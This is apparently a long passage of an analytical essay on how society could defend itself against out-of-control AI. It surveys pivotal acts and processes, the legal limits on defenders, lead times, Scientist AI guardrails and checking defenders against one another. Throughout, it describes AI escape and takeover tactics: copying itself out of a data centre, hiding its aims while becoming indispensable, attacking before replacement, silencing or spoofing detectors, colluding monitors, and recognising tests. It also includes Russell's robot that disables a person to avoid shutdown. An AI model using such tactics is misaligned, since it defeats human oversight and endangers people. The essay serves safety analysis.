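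Critch's own proposal is for a developer to enlist outsiders rather than do everything itself. Before it reaches AGI, it will probably have built other systems with surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential people who didn't believe they were possible, and those people can then help bring in regulation. Critch even favours building devices that could disable computers in an emergency with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics, but he doesn't want AI developers to hold them.

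One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts have usually given up on persuading institutions, so it doesn't help to tell them that the job belongs to the United Nations. The commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch and his critics disagree mainly about whether evidence will persuade governments to act in time. Governments' record on compute thresholds is mixed, since the US federal government dropped its reporting rule in the same year that California adopted one.

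### An immune system for AI

Critch developed the alternative two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, and he sees it as a reason not to let any single company or AI system attempt an act that powerful. He suggests that many institutions could bring about the same result in stages, through what he calls a pivotal process.

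Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. Under Critch's proposal, one group might design the emitters, others build them, and each country install them on its own territory. Each step would cause less alarm because none would change the whole world at once. Critch asks readers to assume that the finished system would be enough to protect the world, and argues only about how to create it.

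In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wondered whether the plan involved a world dictatorship, and what would keep it friendly to its citizens. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague.

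This answer is fair about the immune system. Equipment that can destroy any computer in the world amounts to worldwide coercion, however many institutions own the parts. But if ownership is divided so that a dozen states must each agree before the emitters fire, one reckless state can't use them alone. One state's refusal could also protect a rogue AI on its territory.

A security engineer in the same discussion asked about false alarms. He thought a non-nuclear pulse device would probably need an explosive charge, so acting on a false alarm would amount to launching a missile, possibly at a data centre in China or Russia. He suggested that people review every alert first. Suppose the system examines 100 million machines a day and wrongly flags one in a billion. Without a review, it would strike an innocent target about every ten days. Wrongly disconnecting a machine for an hour would be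 much less serious, but by the time a machine is disconnected, a rogue AI on it may already have copies running elsewhere.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to any taboo on discussing pivotal acts. He argued that if humanity turns out to need one, people should have spent years comparing the options instead of rushing into a plan. He also worried that a process with many participants would hide its flaws and slow down the most careful developers. He distinguished a policy that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. Early in the Covid pandemic, for example, American regulators blocked tests for the virus, which prevented harm from bad tests but led to a shortage that did much more damage.

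Bensinger offered a gentler pivotal act, in which an AGI helps create computer emulations of the best human thinkers. Thousands of copies, thinking much faster than ordinary people, would watch AI projects and intervene only where they saw danger. This defender would be more capable than the attackers it stopped, but it would use that advantage to avoid destroying everyone's property.

Another commenter complained that the idea of a pivotal act draws attention away from gradual improvements, such as a process that gets 20 per cent of developers a year to take safety seriously. How much that would help depends on the time available. If it persuaded a fifth of the remaining careless developers each year, 64 per cent of them would still be careless after two years, and 11 per cent after ten. In 2021 Yudkowsky estimated that the period in which only a few developers have AGI would last between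 three months and two years in the best case. The gradual process would fail on his timetable, but would look much better to somebody who expected a decade.

### Equal capability, unequal rules

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that defenders would be safe even if their AI systems were as capable as the attackers'. One reason is that destroying things is often easier than protecting them. Another is that the people in charge of a good AGI would want it to respect laws and social norms, and would want to check its plans before trusting them, while an AGI that had escaped human control would not have these limits.

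In a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Herd recommends Byrnes's post for its discussion of nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the biggest danger. An AI system trying to start a nuclear war would only have to trick one of the nine nuclear-armed states into firing. A defending AI of equal skill would have to protect the leaders and warning systems of all nine, and most of those states would not give a foreign AI system access to either.

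Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, who published that analysis in July 2025, look more closely at the legal limits. They assume a defensive AI that does what its operators intend, and because its operators have to obey the law, in practice it does too. A hostile system can copy itself onto any server it manages to hack, hire people with stolen money and manipulate whoever is useful. Barten and Martin suggest that LeCun's good AI may not be allowed to stop the bad one. They compare five forms a defender could take.

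| Form of defender | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Private security company | Few legal powers outside its clients' own systems |
| Police | Can act only once somebody breaks the law, and only on its own state's territory |
| Army | Usually can't act against its own citizens, and may start a war if it acts abroad |
| Security service | Can act in secret, but discovery may cause a conflict |
| Sovereign, an AI that has taken over the functions of a state | Only the constitution and legal system |

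Extra intelligence doesn't remove these limits. A hostile system that gained power purely by persuading people might never commit a crime, so the police would never have grounds to act. The owner of a dangerous system might also refuse to let anyone stop it, because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they want it to take over. Barten and Martin point out that anyone who wants to block an AI project in advance needs political support, even after somebody builds a powerful defensive AI.

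A legislature could give defensive AI wider powers, though Barten and Martin warn that these could also threaten citizens. An AI system that broke the law might provoke a backlash so strong that it would have to take over the world to continue defending. It would then be attempting a pivotal act, even if no one had planned one.

Barten and Martin also propose the "single domain theorem", which says that if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then strong defences in every other domain don't help. This is true almost by definition, so the question is whether such a domain exists. They suggest that an exceptionally deadly biological weapon might be enough for a takeover. They estimate, speculatively by their own description, that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security.

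The theorem limits what layers of defence can achieve. Three defences that each stop 90 per cent of attacks let through only one in a thousand if an attack has to get past all of them. If each guards a separate domain instead, an attacker can choose which to face, and one who tries all three will succeed at least once about 27 per cent of the time.

Many defences don't need a superior AI, or any AI. Barten and Martin sort them by how much AI they require and by whether they work before or after deployment, which they define as the moment when a hostile system first tries to achieve a goal. They class screening DNA orders as working before deployment and needing no AI. The table uses their scheme and adds some examples.

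| AI needed | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Screening DNA orders, licensing AI projects | Cutting off electricity |
| Less capable than an AI that could take over | Software that helps to test new models | Software that flags unusual network traffic |
| As capable as an AI that could take over | Research into making AI safe | Fighting a hostile system directly |

Only the bottom row requires anything like parity, and its entries are useful only if people can rely on the defending system to do what they intend. The superiority claim seems most natural to someone who pictures defence as the bottom right-hand box. A society that has done well in the other boxes may seldom need that one, but will need it badly if a hostile system gets past them.

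### A proportionate share

A defender that is no smarter than its attackers may still have far more resources. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano asks when that is enough. He imagines an unaligned AI that controls 1 per cent of the world's resources while people control the rest. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people can then expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence over the future. She divided them into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, there are 100 equal players, and by symmetry each can expect 1 per cent of the influence.

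Taylor's argument needs Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a similar strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. The name comes from a kind of proof in game theory. In the board game Hex, an extra piece never hurts a player, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. The proof shows that the first player has a winning strategy, but it doesn't show what the strategy is.

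People could hardly match the unaligned AI's strategies without help from AI systems that think as well as it does and do what people want. Christiano's assumption therefore requires the defender's AI to be roughly as capable as the attacker's, but not more capable. A defender with 99 per cent of the resources and equally good AI would keep nearly all of its influence, and could do even better if its 99 groups joined to shut the unaligned AI down.

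Christiano began with the possibility that nobody learns to align AI, then listed ten other ways the assumption could fail. For example, an unaligned AI might threaten to kill people, and people may have no equally effective threat to make in return. Many people also care more about the present than about the distant future, so an AI that cared only about the future would save and invest more. Christiano expected this to give the AI a one-time gain rather than a growing one. In the comments, Christiano added that the assumption could also fail if people handed their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

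The researcher Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the same discussion. People make mistakes about their own interests, and they can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. If their AI systems defer to their judgment, those systems will repeat their mistakes, which an unaligned AI can exploit. Christiano answered that a good system would not wait for instructions as narrow as starting a car company. Its owner could ask it to make money and keep the owner in control of the business, and it would work out how. Dai thought this answer relied on a vague idea of what people want, which Christiano interpreted narrowly to argue that the system was safe and broadly to argue that it could compete.

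A more basic difficulty for a civilizational defender is that the assumption concerns whether people keep their share of influence, not whether they survive. Suppose the AI releases a pathogen that destroys 95 per cent of what people control and doesn't harm computers. People's resources fall from 99 units to about 5, while the AI still has 1. The AI's share has risen from 1 per cent to 17 per cent, so people still control most of what is left. But by Bostrom's definition, the attack has devastated civilization. People can't reply in kind, because an AI system doesn't catch diseases.

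A large share of the world's resources is therefore a good defence against slow competition but a poor one against sudden destruction. Resources help against a sudden attack only if the defender spends them beforehand, either on vaccines, sensors and protective equipment or on stopping the attacker.

### Advantages the defender starts with

Legal authority lets a state use other people's skills and property. A minister who knows nothing about chips can order a manufacturer to stop selling them, a bank to freeze an account or an electricity company to disconnect a customer. Barten and Martin list similar assets that a lawful defender may have and an attacker may lack, including money, staff, public trust and cooperation from officials. But orders work only if people obey them and the attacker depends on what those people supply.

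The defender can also prepare before an attack. It can limit how fast data leaves a building, keep backups offline, and decide which machines an AI system may control. None of this requires it to predict a particular attack. But an attacker can prepare in advance too. In one of Barten and Martin's scenarios, an AI system spends years making itself useful to companies and governments while hiding its aims. It gains control of factories and attacks only when people can no longer manage without it. By then, hospitals might stop working if a government switched the system off.

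Numbers can also favour either side. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) that AI systems no more capable than people could still defeat them if the systems outnumbered people, controlled more resources and worked together. If Karnofsky is right, a defender as clever as each of its attackers could still lose.

It is uncertain whether AI systems would cooperate better than people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* suggested that they could read one another's code, copy their minds and learn directly from each other's experience. Another reader replied that early systems may not be able to do this unless developers train them to. AI systems can work together without these methods, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 planned their attack on a message board. On the defender's side, companies and states often keep warnings to themselves,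 but they can sign treaties and set up joint agencies well in advance.

Acting early may be the defender's greatest advantage, because the attacker is still weak then. Some AI systems might even attack while their chance of success is poor, in what Barten and Martin describe as a "blitz". They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who reasons that a model due for replacement within months may have to attack as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such an attack could do great damage, but it would also warn everyone else. A system that expected its successor to share its aims would have less reason to hurry.

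Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's analysis, thinks defences of this sort would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that could invent and plan far better than any human. He values them as a stopgap that provides months or years of extra safety. That time may be very valuable if the defender uses it to reach an agreement or build something better.

### When cutting the power comes too late

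Suppose a company runs an AI system that plans better than anyone in the government. The system uses 32,000 chips in one data centre, and the government decides to stop it.

Banning chip sales to the company won't work now that it has installed chips that will last for years. Cutting the electricity works much faster, as long as officials also shut down the backup generators. An engineer with a court order can do this without understanding anything about AI. If the government turns out to be wrong, it can restore the power, and the company will have lost a few days' work.

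The government has to act before the system copies itself to other computers. Suppose the file that contains the model is one terabyte, which is 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection that carries 10^9 bits a second, copying it takes

8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. If the data centre's equipment limits outgoing traffic to 10^7 bits a second, the copying takes about nine days. A court order that takes two days to obtain will come in time in the second case but not in the first. The equipment that limits the traffic can be very simple, though the AI system must not be able to reprogram it.

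Once copies have escaped, the government needs help from abroad. If they are running in ten countries, and each country has an independent 90 per cent chance of shutting down its copies promptly, the chance that all ten do so is only 35 per cent. Any copies that survive can earn or steal money to rent more chips.

Suppose the number of copies grows by half each week, and that the authorities in all these countries together find and shut down 20 a week. If there are N copies at the start of a week, there will be

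1.5N − 20

at the end of it. The number stays the same if N is 40. If there are 30 copies when the authorities begin, they will have shut down the last one within four weeks. If there are 50, there will be about 90 copies after four weeks and more than 600 after ten.

The copies are equally intelligent in both cases, and the authorities work equally hard. The authorities lose in the second case because they started later. Greater intelligence helps the copies if it lets them spread faster. If their number doubled every week, the authorities would have to begin before there were 20 of them, or find more than 20 a week. They could do that with more investigators, better records of who rents chips, or a rule that lets them disconnect a suspicious machine without waiting for a court.

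All of this assumes the copies run on chips and electricity that somebody else controls. If the system has its own generators and hidden factories, as in Herd's scenario, no supplier can cut it off. The authorities would have to find the sites and use force against a system that had been preparing for them.

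## Keeping the lead, and the danger of the defender that holds it

The authorities who chase escaped copies lose if they start too late. But a defender that is ahead of its attackers can, for a while, do things they can't. Lead time is the period between when the defender gains a capability and when attackers gain it.

Suppose attackers trail by L months, and a defence takes T months to find, build and install. If the defender starts at once, the defence will be ready before attackers catch up only if

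T < L.

If T is larger than L, attackers have the new capability for T − L months before the defence is in place. A more capable defender may shorten only part of T. Suppose finding a remedy takes one month, building it takes another, and installing it takes three. An AI system that did the first two jobs ten times as fast would cut T from 5 months to 3.2, and even if it did them instantly, installation would still take three months.

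Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful guide to L because attackers can strip out their safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that they trailed the best models by about four months. In July 2026, AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. L is zero for an attacker who steals the leading model or gets around its safeguards.

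### Patches and vaccines

AI systems in DARPA's contest took under an hour on average to repair a flaw, so for software nearly all of T is the time spent installing the repair. With the patching delays that the ARPA-H official gave, most sectors would finish within a four-month lead, but hospitals would finish about a year too late.

But the average delay doesn't show how long the slowest organizations take to install a patch. Suppose every organization that hasn't yet installed it has the same chance of doing so each day. If the average delay is m days, the share still unprotected after t days is e^(−t/m).

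| Sector | Unprotected after 4 months | Unprotected after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Health care (average 491 days) | 78% | 65% |
| Other sectors (average 60 to 90 days, taken as 75) | 20% | 6% |

Even where the average delay is well under four months, a fifth of organizations would be exposed when attackers caught up. Attackers can also compare the old and patched versions of a program to work out what the flaw was, so L for that flaw may shrink to a few days once the patch comes out.

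Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. In December, nearly 11 months later, Britain approved the first vaccine to complete large trials. Fully vaccinating half the world's people took about another year. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that friendly superintelligent AI might not remove this delay, because clinical trials and production take longer than design. The attacker could release a second virus during the delay.

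In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would fit inside a four-month lead, with about three weeks left to make and deliver billions of doses. But the defender can't begin work on a vaccine until it knows which pathogen to expect. Until then, it has to use its lead for measures that work against many pathogens, such as masks, air filters and spare factory capacity.

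A defender can therefore waste a large lead by installing defenses slowly. For hospitals, the delay T is about 16 months and the lead L is about four, which leaves a gap of 12 months. Doubling the lead would cut the gap to eight months, but halving the delay would cut it to four.

### Staying ahead

New models keep finding new flaws, so the defender has to win this race repeatedly. If k flaws come to light each month and T is longer than L, attackers can use about k(T − L) of them at any time. If k is ten, T is six months and L is four months, they can use about 20. Faster progress makes this worse by shortening L. If attackers trail by a fixed amount of capability and the whole field starts moving twice as fast, L halves.

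A defender that must always be the most capable system in the world can't spend longer than L testing a new version unless everyone else stops too. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that competition already pushes companies and countries to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Letting AI do the research may be the quickest way to stay ahead. Bengio calls using an untrusted AI system to design its successor a "crazy, dangerous bet", because the system could plant hidden weaknesses in code too complicated for people to read in full.

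Suppose the defender's makers replace it every four months, and each version has a 0.1 per cent chance of a disastrous fault. Over ten years, or 30 versions, the chance of at least one such fault is about 3 per cent. If the chance per version is 1 per cent, the ten-year chance is about 26 per cent.

If an overseer has to be at least as capable as the system it watches, the leading system can be supervised only by itself. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, said that Anthropic seemed to have chosen Mythos to monitor Mythos because it was smarter than the alternatives. He asked why anyone who distrusted a model would trust it to report on itself, and said he would value an independently built judge even if it were much less intelligent. Bengio agreed completely. His usual demand that an overseer match the system's capability therefore has an exception, since a weaker judge without the monitored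 system's motives may be more useful than an equally capable judge that shares them.

### Protector robots

The defender itself could become the threat. In the 2019 thread *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first, the best plan for getting the coffee includes disabling them, even if nobody gave the robot a wish to survive or dominate.

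Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had just co-written an article with LeCun that played down such fears, answered that attacking people would be risky for the robot, because people might build "protector robots". These would be at least as well armed as the coffee robots, and their sole purpose would be to stop other robots from killing humans. Russell called this solution "frankly terrifying" and added that the National Rifle Association, America's gun lobby, would presumably approve.

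Russell didn't elaborate, but Bengio took him to mean that protector robots could also have badly chosen goals, and that they would already be armed. The danger grows with the defender's capability, because if it is smarter than every other system, no other system can be relied on to stop it.

LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. He had also said that Facebook no longer tried to maximize clicks or time spent in its app, which Russell took to show that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Facebook was able to change the objective afterwards, but the makers of a superior defender might be unable to do so if it resisted.

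Whether the danger is worth accepting depends on how serious the outside threat is. The table compares two imaginary defenders. The modest one prevents half of all catastrophic attacks and has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe itself. The superior one prevents 80 per cent of attacks but has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe.

| Defender | Total yearly risk if attackers alone pose 2% | Total yearly risk if attackers alone pose 10% |
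|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Modest | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Superior | 1.4% | 3.0% |

A defender that out-thinks every potential attacker is the better choice only when the threat is grave. Even if stopping the most attacks requires such a defender, the most capable defender may not be the safest one to build.

People could also misuse a defender that worked perfectly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he sees a technical solution to loss of control but not to a power grab.

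### Hacking the detector

An attacker might take over the defender instead of evading it. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one reader argued that this would be hard to prevent in anything like Critch's AI immune system. Finding rogue AI would take far more monitoring than people could do, so computers would have to do most of it. Because the task is difficult, the computers would need large, complex programs, which a clever enough attacker could probably find a way into. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses, by contrast, can be so simple that nobody could hack it without physical access to the machine.

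A rogue AI might only need to silence the alarm until it was strong enough to survive discovery. It could also send back a false report that the weapons aimed at it had fired.

The security engineer who had worried about false alarms replied that complexity matters less than what an attacker can control. Rowhammer, for example, works only on a machine that runs the attacker's code, and it fails against three separate computers that vote on their results. A machine is also much harder to take over if software can't rewrite the memory that holds its program.

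A detector can't shut attackers out completely, because it has to read the traffic they send. The engineer therefore sketched a way to limit the damage. Many machines share the reading. A machine that finds something suspicious can report it only by filling in the blanks on a fixed form, which a separate, very simple device sends to a central supervisor. The supervisor has no connection to the wider network. Each machine also sends the supervisor an encrypted signal 100 times a second, so the supervisor can detect a crash immediately.

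An attacker who took over a reading machine could still send a false alert or suppress a real one, but couldn't easily get further. The engineer noted that suppressing an alert has the same effect as the detector failing to recognise the AI, which could happen without any hacking.

The first reader then asked about updates to the detector. An imprecise detector will either shut down innocent computers or let rogue AI through. If a precise one is never updated, its designers must have solved a very hard problem before the latest AI existed. If they keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the people who write the updates.

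The engineer's design does more to keep an attacker from turning the defender into a weapon than to keep the detector from missing something. Updates also bring back the problem of lead time. If attackers acquire new methods every four months and a safe update takes six months to write and check, the detector will always be out of date.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio's solution is to build a defender that has no goals of its own. His nonprofit, LawZero, calls the design Scientist AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) contrasts a scientist, who tries to understand the world, with an agent, who tries to change it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component, a predictor that reads a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

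Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their mistakes and perhaps their motives. Scientist AI's designers would label the data differently. If a website says the Earth is flat, the training data would record only that somebody made this claim. They would reserve plain factual statements for things such as measurements, proofs and program output, and for hypotheses the predictor considers. To explain why somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to estimate, among other things, whether it is. People can then ask it whether the Earth is flat, rather than what a person would say.

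The training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an AI system rewarded for accurate predictions in the future might lie to make the world easier to predict, and that a world without people would be very predictable. Scientist AI would instead learn only by explaining a fixed set of past data.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor with the goal of getting the number to 10 could steer it there without being wrong. A predictor with no stake in the outcome would treat up and down as mirror images, so it couldn't favour 10 over −10. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image, and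 the researchers acknowledge this gap.

To act as a guardrail, the system estimates the probability of a specified harm if it releases an answer or allows an action, and again if it doesn't. It then compares the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). It blocks the output if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α,

where people choose the threshold α. Suppose releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million. The odds double, so the log-odds rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. A rise from 10 to 18 per cent gives the same result, so a threshold of 0.5 would block both answers.

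Small increases in risk can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, the guardrail would release them all, but together they could raise the chance of harm from one in a million to about 2 per cent. Five people planning a biological attack could spread such questions over a year. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the total risk stays within a limit, and they suggest giving the system a risk budget.

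### How strong the guarantee is

The main theorem bounds the probability of training a dangerous predictor at C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar overall error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

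A tiny R proves little by itself, because networks that play good chess are also extremely rare among untrained ones, and training still finds them by rewarding good moves. The argument therefore depends on C, and hence on whether training could lead towards dangerous predictors by accident. Removing rewards for consequences closes the most obvious route to them. But in practice nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments could show R is too large but could not by themselves prove it is small.

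The theorem also leaves out much of what a civilizational defender would face, including questions designed to fool the predictor, people who misuse an honest predictor, and mistakes caused by too little data. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is "hopeless". He proposes training the agent and its guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's errors. That might work for a company's own products, but attackers won't let a defender train their AI systems.

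The guardrail's rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. A defender deciding whether to raid a laboratory can't assume this, since doing nothing might let an attack go ahead. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

Another objection is that the predictor may have beliefs it can't put into words. The researchers say their design only partly solves this. Wiblin asked whether a system that learned about truth mainly from mathematics and science could apply the idea to politics or psychology. Bengio answered that if it couldn't, its probabilities would be far from 0 and 1, which he considers the honest result.

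By late 2026 the design was still mostly theory. The researchers had specified what the data labelling must achieve but had not finished a method for doing it. LawZero plans both to train small models from scratch and to adapt larger existing ones. Adapting existing models would be cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee. Bengio said his team had found that most open-weight models score worse on standard tests after a little extra training of any kind, which makes it hard to tell whether the new method reduces capability. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the nonprofit will spend the C$300 million on researchers and computing. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

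If Scientist AI works, it will weaken the case against a superior defender, because a highly capable system would no longer have hidden goals. But it wouldn't settle who controls the defender, and Bengio himself points out that somebody could remove the guardrail.

### Defenders that check one another

Several defenders could watch one another instead. The science-fiction writer David Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. He argues that societies restrain powerful people by setting rivals against them, as courts do with opposing lawyers, and that AI systems could likewise gain by reporting one another's misconduct. No defender would then need to be superior to all the others.

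They could also be narrow. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests training specialists without knowledge of persuasion or hacking, so that even one that was superhuman in its field could not escape human control alone. One might read DNA orders and another sewage data. But if they were agents that wanted to survive, they might combine their skills. Copies of one model would be especially likely to collude, since they would probably have the same goals.

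People could test for collusion by staging attacks and seeing which defenders reported them. If half the attacks were staged, defenders that agreed to ignore five attacks would have a 97 per cent chance of ignoring at least one staged attack and exposing themselves. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced systems can now tell when they are in a test and change their behaviour.

Defenders can also fail together without colluding. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. But if they share a blind spot that hides 5 per cent of attacks, and each independently misses 10 per cent of the rest, together they miss about 6 per cent. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot could not bring this below 5 per cent. Checkers from different makers, with different training data, would probably share fewer blind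 spots, though many AI companies train their models on data from the same internet.

Control could also be divided. Bengio wants a coalition of governments to develop advanced AI together under a treaty that forbids them from using it to dominate others. Suppose each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of turning bad over some period.

| Who must approve an action | Chance that bad governments can misuse the defender | Chance that they can block it |
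|---|---|---|
| One government | 10% | 10% |
| Any six of ten | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

A majority rule protects well against both misuse and paralysis, while a unanimity rule makes the defender easy to paralyse. But governments don't turn bad independently of one another, and Wiblin objected that a coalition might agree to oppress everyone outside it. Bengio would start with democracies and eventually include the whole world.

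Divided control also takes time, which adds to T. If ten governments reviewed a new defence one after another, and each took two weeks, approval alone would take 20 weeks and use up a four-month lead. They could instead review it at the same time, or agree in advance on a few reversible steps that any one of them may take alone.
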